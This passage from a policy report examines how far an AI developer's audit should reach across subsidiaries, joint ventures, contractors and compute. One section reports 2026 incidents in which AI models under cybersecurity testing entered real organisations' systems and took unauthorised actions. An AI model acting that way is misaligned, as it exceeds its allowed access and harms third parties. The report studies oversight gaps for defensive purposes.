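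Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, exploited a similar weakness in accounting rules. It used special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for one narrow task, to keep debt out of its consolidated accounts. One of them, JEDI, was a partnership with a California public pension fund. Enron did not consolidate JEDI because the two partners shared control. When the pension fund wanted to leave in 1997, Enron arranged for Chewco, a new entity managed by an Enron employee, to buy the fund's share.

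Under the accounting practice of the time, a company could leave a special-purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and contributed equity worth at least 3 per cent of its assets. Enron left out Chewco, which did not have enough independent equity, and JEDI, a partnership in which Chewco had invested. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it should have consolidated both since 1997, and the correction added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. Even an entity that met the 3 per cent requirement could depend on its sponsor for almost all its money.

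The US accounting standards board responded in 2003 with a test based on gains and losses. If an entity had too little equity to operate without outside financial support, the company that would bear most of its expected losses, or receive most of its expected gains, had to consolidate it. This test can identify a sponsor that owns no shares. It misses a company that directs another's research without taking financial risk, and the result depends on forecasts that the sponsor helps to make. In 2009 the board replaced the calculation with a test that requires both power over the entity's most important activities and exposure to significant gains or losses.

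International accounting rules use a similar combination. An investor controls a company if it has power over the company's main activities, is exposed to returns that vary with the company's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns. Returns can include non-cash benefits, such as access to proprietary knowledge. In their reasons for the standard, *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, the standard-setters explain that companies had previously disagreed about when an investor with less than half the votes had control and how to treat special-purpose entities.

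According to Moore Global's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, an investor can have power without a majority if a contract with other shareholders provides it, or if the other shareholders are small and widely dispersed. This makes the control test harder to avoid than a share count, but it also requires more judgement. The test still misses ventures in which two partners must agree on every important decision, because neither partner controls the venture alone and so neither consolidates it as a subsidiary.

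US banking law sets a lower threshold for control. A company controls a bank if it can vote 25 per cent of any class of the bank's voting shares, if it controls the election of most directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it exercises a controlling influence over management or policies. Two or three owners can therefore control the same bank at once. Applied to an AI audit, this test would cover most joint ventures between large companies, as well as some investors that know little about the developer's daily work. It could miss a partner that holds model weights but no shares, unless someone finds a controlling influence.

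In US labour law, several companies can count as one employer if they form an integrated enterprise. The factors are interrelated operations, common management, centralised control of labour relations and common ownership. In a 1965 case, the Supreme Court allowed the labour board to combine the receipts of several radio stations, which together passed the board's revenue threshold. The test suits AI companies that share engineers and code, but it works less well when a company with its own managers and staff runs a copy of the developer's model.

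Veil piercing lets a court disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner, usually to make the owner pay the company's debts. The claimant generally has to show some abuse, such as fraud or the mixing of company money with the owner's. An auditor can rarely use this doctrine to set the scope of an audit, because it depends on a court's decision after something has gone wrong. It also does not apply to a separate company with an honest business purpose.

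### A 45 per cent joint venture

Suppose Alder Models owns 45 per cent of Birch Labs, a joint venture that fine-tunes Alder's unreleased model for scientific work. A cloud company owns 35 per cent, a pension fund owns 20 per cent, and voting rights are proportional to shareholdings. Alder appoints two of Birch's five directors and supplies 60 of its 90 engineers.

The owners have put in $400 million of equity, and Alder has guaranteed $600 million of chip leases. If Birch failed completely and the leased chips were worthless, Alder would lose its 45 per cent of the equity, or $180 million, plus the $600 million guarantee, which is 78 per cent of the $1 billion total. The 2003 accounting test used expected losses, so Alder's exact share would depend on the probability of each outcome, but the guarantee could easily raise it above half.

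| Test | Does Alder Models control Birch Labs? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | No | Alder has 45 per cent |
| Power to direct, with a share in the returns | Probably not, but yes if a contract lets Alder set the research plan | Alder appoints two of five directors, and the other owners are large enough to outvote it |
| Most of the gains or losses | Probably yes | Alder guaranteed the leases |
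| Banking law | Yes, and so does the cloud company | Both hold at least 25 per cent of the votes |
| Integrated enterprise | Arguable | Alder supplies most of the engineers but lacks majority ownership |
| Veil piercing | No | The venture has real partners, real capital and no sign of fraud |

The second row could change without any transfer of shares, because international accounting rules treat dependence on an investor's technology or staff as a sign of power, though not as proof on its own. It could also change if the cloud company sold its 35 per cent to thousands of small investors, since Alder's 45 per cent might then be enough to win every vote.

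Whichever of these results applies, engineers at Birch Labs use and modify a model that the audit of Alder Models is supposed to cover. The audit's list should therefore include the venture because of its work, even if the parties choose majority ownership as their test of control.

### Adding companies because of their work

Once the auditor has recorded both control and work, it might make these decisions for the Alder group. Dogwood AI is an invented start-up that former Alder employees founded.

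| Entity | Link to Alder Models | Control | Covered work | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Holdings | Parent | Controls Alder Models | Approves budgets and release dates | Include its governance |
| Alder Research | Sister company | Same parent | Trained a model that the whole group uses | Include |
| Alder Chips | Wholly owned subsidiary | Yes | Runs the data centres | Include its sites and records |
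| Alder Payments | Wholly owned subsidiary | Yes | None, because it only handles billing | Leave out and record why |
| Birch Labs | 45 per cent stake, shared staff and weights | Depends on the test | Fine-tunes the unreleased model | Include that work |
| Dogwood AI | $200 million loan and an exclusive contract | No | Tests the unreleased model | Include that work |

Alder can give the auditor access to its subsidiaries because it controls them. Birch Labs, the joint venture, can refuse access, because Alder can't approve it without the votes of other directors. Alder would therefore have to secure access in the joint venture agreement, ideally before it sends Birch the weights. For Dogwood AI, an independent company, the auditor would rely on the contract under which Dogwood tests the model.

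An audit can include an entity without examining all of it. The auditor of Alder Models should know who can copy the weights, what training the engineers have done and which safeguards they have removed, but does not need to read Birch's correspondence with its scientific customers. The venture's other owners are also more likely to agree to this narrower scope.

A work-based rule depends on the auditor having accurate information about what each entity does. Alder Payments, a billing company, might rent a small cluster next year, and the developer could use it to keep work out of the audit. The auditor should record the evidence for each exclusion and check it again at the next audit.

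### One auditor for the whole group

When a list includes companies in several countries, one team may not be able to examine them all. Dividing the work between auditors brings in local knowledge, but it can leave no auditor with a view of the whole group.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, its two main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. Until 1987 one firm audited the Luxembourg bank and another the Cayman bank, and no single supervisor was responsible for the whole group. This helped BCCI hide its fraud, because neither firm could see both sides of a transaction between the two banks.

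Price Waterhouse became auditor of the whole BCCI group in 1987, but regulators did not close the bank until July 1991, so a single auditor was evidently not enough by itself. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from major economies, had recommended consolidated supervision before the collapse. In 1992 it issued minimum standards under which a capable home authority should supervise each international banking group on a consolidated basis, and a host country could restrict a bank whose home authority fell short.

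Financial auditors have a detailed standard for dividing and combining audit work across a corporate group, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022). Under this standard, a group auditor plans the audit, directs the auditors of individual parts and remains responsible for the opinion. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023, according to the IAASB's *Introduction to International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022).

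The standard calls each part a component, and the group auditor decides the boundaries of each one. A component may be a company, a function, a business activity or a combination of these. An AI auditor could likewise treat "storage of unreleased weights" at six companies as one component, rather than review each company separately and miss the transfers between them.

Before accepting the work, the group auditor must judge whether enough evidence is likely to be available. Group management must agree to provide the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to people within the group. The group auditor then chooses the components to examine and asks each component auditor to confirm they will cooperate. The group auditor must also check whether the component auditors are competent, have enough time and will follow the ethical rules, including those on independence.

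The group auditor tells the component auditors about relevant risks and known related parties, meaning people or companies with close ties to the group. The component auditors report back on errors, suspected fraud, weak controls and any related parties that group management had not identified. Reporting these unidentified parties would be useful in an AI audit, since an auditor examining Alder Research may be the first to notice that Alder's engineers also work for Dogwood AI.

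The group auditor discusses significant findings, decides whether to read more of the component auditor's files, and arranges further work if the original work was inadequate. The final report may not mention a component auditor unless the law requires it. Even then, it must make clear that the mention does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility. Under the same rule, a lead AI auditor would remain responsible for a missed model even if a local firm had examined the site.

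Component auditors also work to lower error limits than the group auditor, because small errors can add up. Unexplained computing power could add up in the same way. Suppose an AI auditor allows each of ten companies up to 3.5 million unexplained chip-hours, 5 per cent of the 70 million needed for a frontier training run. Together the companies could have 35 million, half of a frontier run, without any of them exceeding its limit.

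Under the financial standard, a group can also include entities that the parent company does not control. Group accounts can include joint ventures through the equity method, under which an investor reports its share of the venture's results without adding in all its assets and debts. The IAASB's *Group Audits* says one aim of the revision was to clarify how the standard applies to such entities. Birch Labs could therefore be part of a financial group audit even if Alder Models did not control it.

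The financial auditor must evaluate whether the accounts include every entity that the accounting rules require. An AI auditor can start from that work but cannot rely on it to identify every relevant entity, because financial auditors concentrate on amounts large enough to affect the accounts. A small company with one server and a copy of the model weights may be financially trivial.

### Export controls and the 50 per cent rule

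US export controls are the closest example in technology of a rule that applies to named companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies that generally cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too.

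In October 2023 BIS put Shanghai Biren Technology, a Chinese chip designer, on the Entity List together with at least seven of its subsidiaries. Biren then formed two more subsidiaries, which were still free of US restrictions a year and a half later, according to Kharon, a company that sells ownership screening. One of them lists chip design and technology imports among its activities. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, founded a wholly owned subsidiary about five weeks after it was added to the list and gave it 450 million yuan (about $63 million) in capital.

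Kharon presents these companies as diversion risks, and it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its account does not show that any of the three bought goods their parents could not buy, and growing technology firms set up subsidiaries for many reasons. The cases do show that a parent can create a company that is not on a named list within weeks, and that the regulator must make a new decision to add it.

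The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its affiliates rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), partly because it worried that companies on its export restriction lists would keep founding new affiliates. It had frequently needed further rules to add affiliates by name. The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities own 50 per cent or more. It followed a test the US Treasury had long used for financial sanctions.

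The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. In one of the official examples, listed companies A and B own 35 and 15 per cent of company C. Together they own 50 per cent, so the restrictions apply to C. If C owns half of company D, the restrictions apply to D as well. The rule counts C's whole stake in D because C is itself restricted, even though multiplying the percentages would give A and B an indirect stake of only 25 per cent.

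An audit agreement could use the same method for joint ventures between AI developers. If two audited developers each owned 25 per cent of a laboratory, neither would have a majority, but their combined 50 per cent would bring the laboratory into scope. Birch Labs would still fall outside, because the only audited developer among its owners has 45 per cent.

The rule's main gap is that it does not automatically cover control without majority ownership. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that a listed company could hold 49 per cent of a foreign company and appoint most of its board without automatically triggering the restrictions. BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping boards as a warning sign that calls for further checks. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot determine how much, it must resolve the doubt, obtain a licence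 or find an exception before shipping.

That last provision would work well in an audit. The developer usually has better access to ownership records than the auditor, so the audit terms could treat any linked company with unclear ownership as in scope until the developer proves otherwise. BIS also lets affected companies apply for an exclusion, and a similar process would be a sensible safeguard against including companies that should be out of scope.

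The affiliates rule operated for only about six weeks, too short a time to show much about how well its ownership test works. As part of a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and it has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS has neither withdrawn nor substantively revised the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), so the restrictions will return on that date unless BIS acts again.

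In the meantime, BIS has gone back to listing companies individually. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider of computing power, and six affiliates over concerns that AI chips were being diverted to China (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). The Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024 (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). While the suspension lasts, any other Megaspeed affiliate would need its own listing.

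A separate rule on remote access to chips uses a broader test. It covers companies headquartered in China and several other countries, and any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide these companies with more than the computing power of roughly 760 H100 chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

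A subsidiary in Singapore falls under the remote-access rule from its first day if its ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership and control, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But a joint venture may have no single ultimate parent, and an auditor who adopted the ultimate-parent test would still need a separate provision for companies like Birch Labs.

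### The argument over corporate splitting

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that developers might divide their spending between companies to stay below a regulatory threshold. They expect this to be especially obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. They also argue that the law can already deal with such evasion through doctrines including veil piercing, the integrated-enterprise test, common control in banking, and substantive consolidation, under which a bankruptcy court treats several companies as one.

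The argument that splitting up a developer would be visible is strong for the largest projects. A developer that spends $12 billion a year would need at least thirteen companies to keep each one's spending below $1 billion. These companies would have to share chips, engineers and weights to build one competitive model. Suppliers, investors and employees would notice, and a law that adds affiliates' spending together would remove the benefit of splitting.

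The legal doctrines support their argument unevenly. One of the veil-piercing cases they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, concerned a New York taxi owner who had spread his cabs over ten companies. In 1966 the state's highest court held that the complaint did not justify making him personally liable, since dividing a business this way was not fraud in itself. They also cite *Owens Corning*, in which a federal appeals court refused in 2005 to consolidate a bankrupt group. The radio-station case supports their argument better, because the Supreme Court allowed the labour board to combine companies to meet a threshold.

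These doctrines do not by themselves give an AI auditor the right to enter a sister company. Congress wrote the 25 per cent test into banking law, and the labour board uses the integrated-enterprise test to decide who counts as an employer. An AI auditor could rely on a similar test only if a legislature put it into an audit law, or the developer and auditor put it into their contract.

Experience with export controls suggests that a rule naming individual companies will fail if their owner keeps founding new ones. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) makes the same argument about spyware vendors, which set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid restrictions at home. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The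 parent companies were on a Pentagon list, but it limits the Pentagon's own purchases and did not forbid these sales.

These examples are an imperfect guide to audits. A chip exporter may know little about a foreign customer's owners, while an auditor can demand the group's records as a condition of the work. The threat of losing essential technology also gives listed companies a stronger motive to reorganise than the cost of a yearly audit would give a developer. The examples still support a definition that automatically includes new group companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably agree, since they suggest that rules may need to cover closely related groups of entities.

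Partnerships between AI companies are a harder case, because their structure is public and regulators have already examined it. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, and found that nearly all fell outside merger law.

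The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. The influence came from Microsoft's investment, its informal access to OpenAI's governance, its role as exclusive supplier of computing power and its exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The authority still concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had found other investors and was becoming less dependent on Microsoft's computing power.

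After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, assuming all convertible interests were converted into shares. It also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. If the whole stake carried ordinary votes, it would exceed the 25 per cent threshold in banking law but remain far below a majority. An auditor could therefore put the two companies in the same group or in different ones, depending on the test.

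Merger law has a different purpose from an audit, and Vaithyanathan acknowledges that a broader test could capture ordinary investments. An audit can avoid that problem by basing its scope on the work each entity does. A partner that trains or runs an unreleased model should be in scope for that activity even if it holds no shares. An investor with 27 per cent of the shares may need no examination if it has no access to the weights.

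Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument thus covers a large developer that moves spending, staff or major training runs between companies it controls. The export cases concern work moved to a new subsidiary that is not on a list of named companies, including work too small to affect a spending threshold. The partnerships concern work done by a company that the developer influences but does not control. Such a partner would remain outside the group even if all its work were visible.

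Neither side fully addresses the case where a developer sends a copy of the weights to a small company with no shareholding, shared director or visible funding linking it to the developer. Such a transfer would not change anyone's revenue or ownership, and no doctrine of corporate control would apply. The auditor would have to find it through the weights' access records or the engineers who work on the model.

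## Following work to contractors and evaluation firms

Developers give unreleased models to firms in which they own no shares. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, has done such work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Two venture capital firms led its $80 million funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. An auditor who traced the subsidiaries, directors and loans of any of these four clients would probably not find Irregular.

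Lowering the ownership threshold, even from 50 per cent to 5, would not bring a contractor into the audit's scope if the developer owns no stake in it. A client also does not control a contractor just by giving it instructions, since the contractor still chooses its own staff, equipment and other customers.

### Listing functions instead of owners

The auditor can list the functions involved in building and running a frontier model and ask who performed each one during the audit period. It may have been one of the developer's own teams, a sister company or an outside firm.

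| Function | Outside party that may perform it | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data suppliers, labelling firms, freelance experts | Purchase orders, licences, delivery records for data sets |
| Reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored) | Specialist software firms | Contracts, code deliveries, lists of the model versions the supplier could run |
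| Dangerous-capability tests | Evaluation firms, universities, government institutes | Test plans, access permissions, transcripts of the tests |
| Security | Firms that monitor the developer's systems or try to break into them | Engagement letters, administrator accounts, incident tickets |
| Hosting of weights | Cloud providers, data-centre operators | Hosting contracts, transfer logs, records of encryption keys |
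| Internal agents | Software firms that build or run agents on the developer's systems | Agent accounts, permissions, activity logs |

Several firms may share one function. Gomez and colleagues write that developers already commission tests for dangerous capabilities from METR, tests for deception from Apollo Research and tests of cyber-attack skills from Irregular.

The auditor then needs to know what each firm received. A firm with remote access sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers, so the developer can keep logs. A firm with a copy of the weights can run or retrain the model on its own machines, where the developer may not see any of this work. The auditor should also record whether the firm could switch off safeguards, connect the model to the internet or pass its access to someone else. A data supplier that delivers files and has no access to a model needs much less attention.

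The auditor should check the developer's answers against records that other people keep. Suppose Alder Models names three testing firms. Its payment ledger shows a fourth, which one research team hired directly. Its access logs show an account for a fifth tester, a university group that works for free and so doesn't appear in the ledger. The logs can be incomplete too, since a firm that received the weights on a drive may not have an account.

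### Inclusive and carve-out reports

Accountants who examine outsourced services have two standard ways to deal with subcontractors. The Journal of Accountancy says service-organisation reports provide information customers need to assess the risks of an outsourced service. In one type, a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and related matters. AI developers already use SOC 2 reports to reassure customers.

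HBS's *SOC Reporting Controls of Subservice Organization* defines a subservice organisation as a service company that does part of another service company's work. According to a comparison from the US Department of Labor (2022), the examined company's management may choose how the report treats such a firm.

Under the inclusive method, the report describes the controls of both the company and its subcontractor. The auditor tests both and gives an opinion that covers both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. The carve-out method leaves the subcontractor's services out of the examination, but the report must still describe what the subcontractor does and what types of controls it should have, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The company must also review the subcontractor regularly and show the auditor that it does, according to Scytale,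 which sells compliance software.

Suppose Alder Models hires Cedar Testing, an invented independent firm, to test an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. If Alder's AI audit used the same two methods, a reader would learn different things from each method.

| Reader's question | Inclusive report | Carve-out report |
|---|---|---|
| Does an outside firm test Alder's unreleased models? | Yes, and the report describes Cedar's work and its controls | Yes, but the report describes only the work and the controls Alder expects |
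| Were Cedar's test machines cut off from the internet? | The auditor tested this and reports the result | Alder expects them to be, but the auditor did not check |
| Does Alder supervise Cedar? | The auditor tests Alder's supervision as well as Cedar's controls | The auditor tests only Alder's supervision |
| Could a fault at Cedar change the auditor's opinion? | Yes | Only if it exposed a fault in Alder's supervision |

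Alder could therefore receive a clean carve-out report even if Cedar's machines were connected to the internet. A careful reader would at least see that the opinion relied on a control the auditor had not tested. An audit report that doesn't mention contractors is worse, because the reader cannot tell whether Alder has no contractors or the auditor never asked about them.

If Cedar has its own SOC 2 report, Alder's auditor can use it to fill part of the gap. Schellman, an audit firm, suggests asking whether the subcontractor received an unqualified opinion and whether its auditor noted exceptions that affect the client. It also suggests checking that the client performs the controls the subcontractor expects it to perform. For example, Cedar might expect Alder to state in writing whether each test needs the internet. If Alder doesn't, the two firms may run a test with different assumptions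 about internet access.

The auditor should also compare the periods that Cedar's report and Alder's audit cover. If the report runs to September and the audit to December, nobody has examined Cedar for the last three months of the audit period. Cedar's report may also exclude the cloud provider that hosts its tests, which would leave the machines unexamined.

The Department of Labor's comparison describes another type of examination that doesn't offer this choice. When an accountant examines a company's whole cybersecurity programme, management must describe every control in it and is responsible for them all, including those that outside firms perform. An AI audit could treat contractors that hold weights or run models without safeguards this way, and carve out other contractors.

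### The 2026 incidents in outside tests

In several outside tests in 2026, AI models gained access to real companies' systems or used real online services without permission.

| Developer | Who ran the test | What was wrong with the set-up | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, using Irregular's test environment | The machines had unintended internet access | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July |
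| OpenAI | Irregular | The machines had unintended internet access | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Meta | Irregular | The machine had unintended internet access | Irregular, which told Meta before Meta's statement of 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | The machines had unintended internet access | Irregular, which told Google in late July |
| OpenAI and another lab | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Internet access was intentional, but the agents had no clear limits on its use | AISI, on 28 July |

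OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines that breach. After the disclosure, Anthropic began to check its own old tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published its findings three days later.

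Irregular then told its other clients. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had mistaken a real website for part of the test. According to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full account. Meta's statement did not name the model or the company whose service the model had entered.

Google did not confirm until September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. It had seen no need to announce this because the model did no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting. The article also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI states that the incidents at outside testers were separate.

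Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain, and the test machines could reach that domain over the internet. Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which involved a shared name. Both accounts could be true if the same network fault affected several scenarios, but Irregular has published too little technical detail to show whether it did.

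Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the firm had not set up the isolation controls as intended, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic accepts part of the responsibility and acknowledges that both firms could have checked the internet connections beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran and reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

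AISI, a government body, had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs and found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. Anthropic later published a review of how its Mythos 5 model behaved in an AISI test that summer, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

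The incidents at Irregular were failures of oversight at a contractor, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a developer used Irregular to evade an audit. The developers wanted the tests in order to find dangerous capabilities before release. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single faulty test environment is a matter of supplier management, whereas four separate losses of control would have shown something about the models. But an audit limited to the developers' own premises would have missed the faulty machines, and it would miss work deliberately hidden at a contractor for the same reason.

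A carve-out report on one of these developers could have listed isolation from the internet among the controls the developer expected of Irregular. An inclusive examination would have had a better chance of finding the fault, but only if the auditor chose the right test. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so an auditor who read 300 transcripts at random would have had at most a 3 per cent chance of seeing one. Trying to reach an outside website from an affected machine would have revealed the open connection immediately, even if no model had yet used it.

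Three US agencies took a similar view in voluntary practices they issued on 16 October 2026. They advise operators to expect AI agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### Contract terms that extend the audit

An auditor usually has no contract with the developer's contractors, and the FRONTIER Act mentions contractors but does not expressly give the auditor a right to enter their premises. The developer therefore has to obtain that access through its own contracts. Participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

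An audit clause should give both the developer and its external auditor access to the machines, logs and employees involved in the developer's work, and let the auditor test network settings directly. The clause also needs to remain in force after the contract ends, because otherwise a contractor that finished its tests in March could refuse an auditor who arrived in October.

These rights cover only the contractor unless it has to extend them to its subcontractors. If Cedar rents its test machines from a small hosting firm, Alder's contract should require Cedar to put the same audit terms into its contract with that firm, and to require the firm to do the same with its subcontractors. A large cloud provider may refuse special terms for one customer's auditor, in which case Alder could accept the provider's SOC 2 report and the activity logs it makes available to customers.

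Alder also needs notice before Cedar brings in a new subcontractor. The notice should state the firm's name, country, work and planned access to the model. A 30-day period would give Alder time to object and the auditor time to update the list of functions. Since evaluation firms sometimes have only two or three days to finish their tests, the contract could allow shorter notice for a subcontractor that Alder has already approved.

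The retention period for logs should reflect how long incidents can go unnoticed. On 24 July, Anthropic's review found incidents from April, the earliest of which had happened at least 85 days before. A contractor that deleted its logs after 60 days would already have lost part of the evidence. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a security company's co-founder, cites another case in which Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police. A yearly audit requires logs to be kept even longer. If an audit of 2028 ends in June 2029, the auditor will need the logs from January 2028 about 18 months after the contractor created them.

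The logs must also show how the contractor set up each test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary, proposes a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the internet access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model's safeguard settings and whether other clients shared the environment. A contractual promise that "the environment is isolated" cannot replace this record, which is needed when that promise turns out to be false.

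The contract should forbid the contractor from moving or copying the weights without telling the developer first. The ban should cover backups, versions the contractor has fine-tuned and transfers between its own offices. Since a trained model fits on a single drive, the developer also needs a way to detect a breach. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should pay particular attention to channels through which someone could copy weights under the October practices. Where a test allows it, the developer can avoid much of the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving the contractor remote access.

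The same practices call for preserving weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires. A rule requiring contractors to delete everything when a test ends should therefore have an exception for incidents, with the copies kept somewhere the developer and auditor both know about.

### Contractors that serve rival developers

A contractor with several clients owes confidentiality to all of them. Alder's auditor may want to inspect Cedar's shared test environment, but the logs there could reveal the capabilities of a rival's unreleased model. Cedar would have a legitimate reason to refuse, but it could also use that reason to hide a mistake.

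Irregular's clients and the public faced this difficulty in August. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm declined to say whether the flaw had affected developers other than the three then known. Irregular later published its own findings but still gave no total number of incidents, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The firm said it had waited for its customers to comment publicly first. The four developers' disclosures spanned seven weeks.

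Ordinary incident clauses make this worse because they usually require notice only when the client's own data or work is affected. SC Media's commentary proposes that a contractor should also have to notify a client of any serious defect in an environment that the client's tests used, even if someone else's test revealed it. The client could then ask the contractor to check all its past runs against the faulty set-up.

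For example, Cedar might discover in May, through a rival's test, that version 12 of its test environment was open to the internet. Under the wider clause, Cedar would have to tell Alder that 40 of its runs between January and April used version 12, and whether any of them had made outside connections. It could do this without identifying the rival. If Cedar had not recorded which version each run used, it would have to work this out from whatever logs remained.

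The clients could also agree on one auditor to examine the shared environment and give them all the same report, as SOC 2 auditors do for other services. This would cost the contractor less than separate visits from every client's auditor, and the auditor could compare records that no single client may see. Access to especially sensitive records could be limited to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for AI audits generally.

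Auditors may hire evaluation firms too. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting when an auditor lacks the necessary expertise, and few firms can test the most capable models. Alder's auditor might therefore hire Cedar to assess a model that Cedar had already tested for Alder. The auditor should disclose Cedar's relationship with Alder and have someone else examine Cedar's work.

### Contractors abroad

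Irregular is based in Israel and AISI belongs to the British government. Local rules on secrecy, employment or data protection may limit what a foreign contractor can show an American auditor. A government institute may refuse a private auditor any access to its systems, regardless of its agreement with the developer.

The developer can ask a foreign contractor to consent in advance to inspection and to agree on which country's courts will settle disputes. A local audit firm can then do the inspection under the lead auditor's direction, as in a financial group audit. If local law would block the inspection, the developer should keep the weights in its own country and offer remote access instead.

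Incident reports also need to be usable across borders. Eurasia Review's article argues for a common format that records the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained the incident and its effects. AISI detected the unauthorised activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. An agreed deadline and format could shorten that delay without giving the developer or its auditor access to AISI's systems.

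The developer should also receive a complete copy of the test logs as the work proceeds. Anthropic could search its test runs without entering Irregular's premises, and it has discussed giving METR all the transcripts for an outside review. Those transcripts show what the models did, but they reveal little about who else had access to the machines or whether another copy of the weights existed. An auditor would still need the contractor's records or an on-site inspection.

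## Accounting for the computing power

Training or running a model takes chips, whoever does the work and wherever they do it. An auditor can therefore look for missing work by accounting for the developer's computing power. The auditor first compares the developer's list of chips with the records of suppliers, landlords and other outside firms, which may reveal undeclared chips. The auditor then compares the hours the declared chips could have run with the jobs in the developer's logs, which may reveal unlogged work. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power in the non-public information that developers should show their auditors.

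### Comparing the chip list with outside records

An auditor can start with the developer's asset register, but the developer can edit it. Records that another firm made for its own purposes are harder to falsify, because the developer would need that firm's help or have to forge its documents. The auditor should get these records directly from the other firm, as financial auditors do when they ask a bank to confirm a client's balance.

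| Record | Who holds it | What the auditor can compare with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chip invoices and delivery notes | Chip maker, server builder, reseller or carrier | Number and type of chips delivered, and where |
| Leases | Landlord or data-centre operator | Addresses, and the power available at each |
| Cloud invoices | Cloud provider | Rented chips and hours |
| Electricity bills and meter readings | Utility or landlord | Power used at each site |
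| Insurance schedules | Insurer or broker | Addresses and value of equipment |
| Asset register and job logs | The developer itself | Nothing independent, so these are the records to test |

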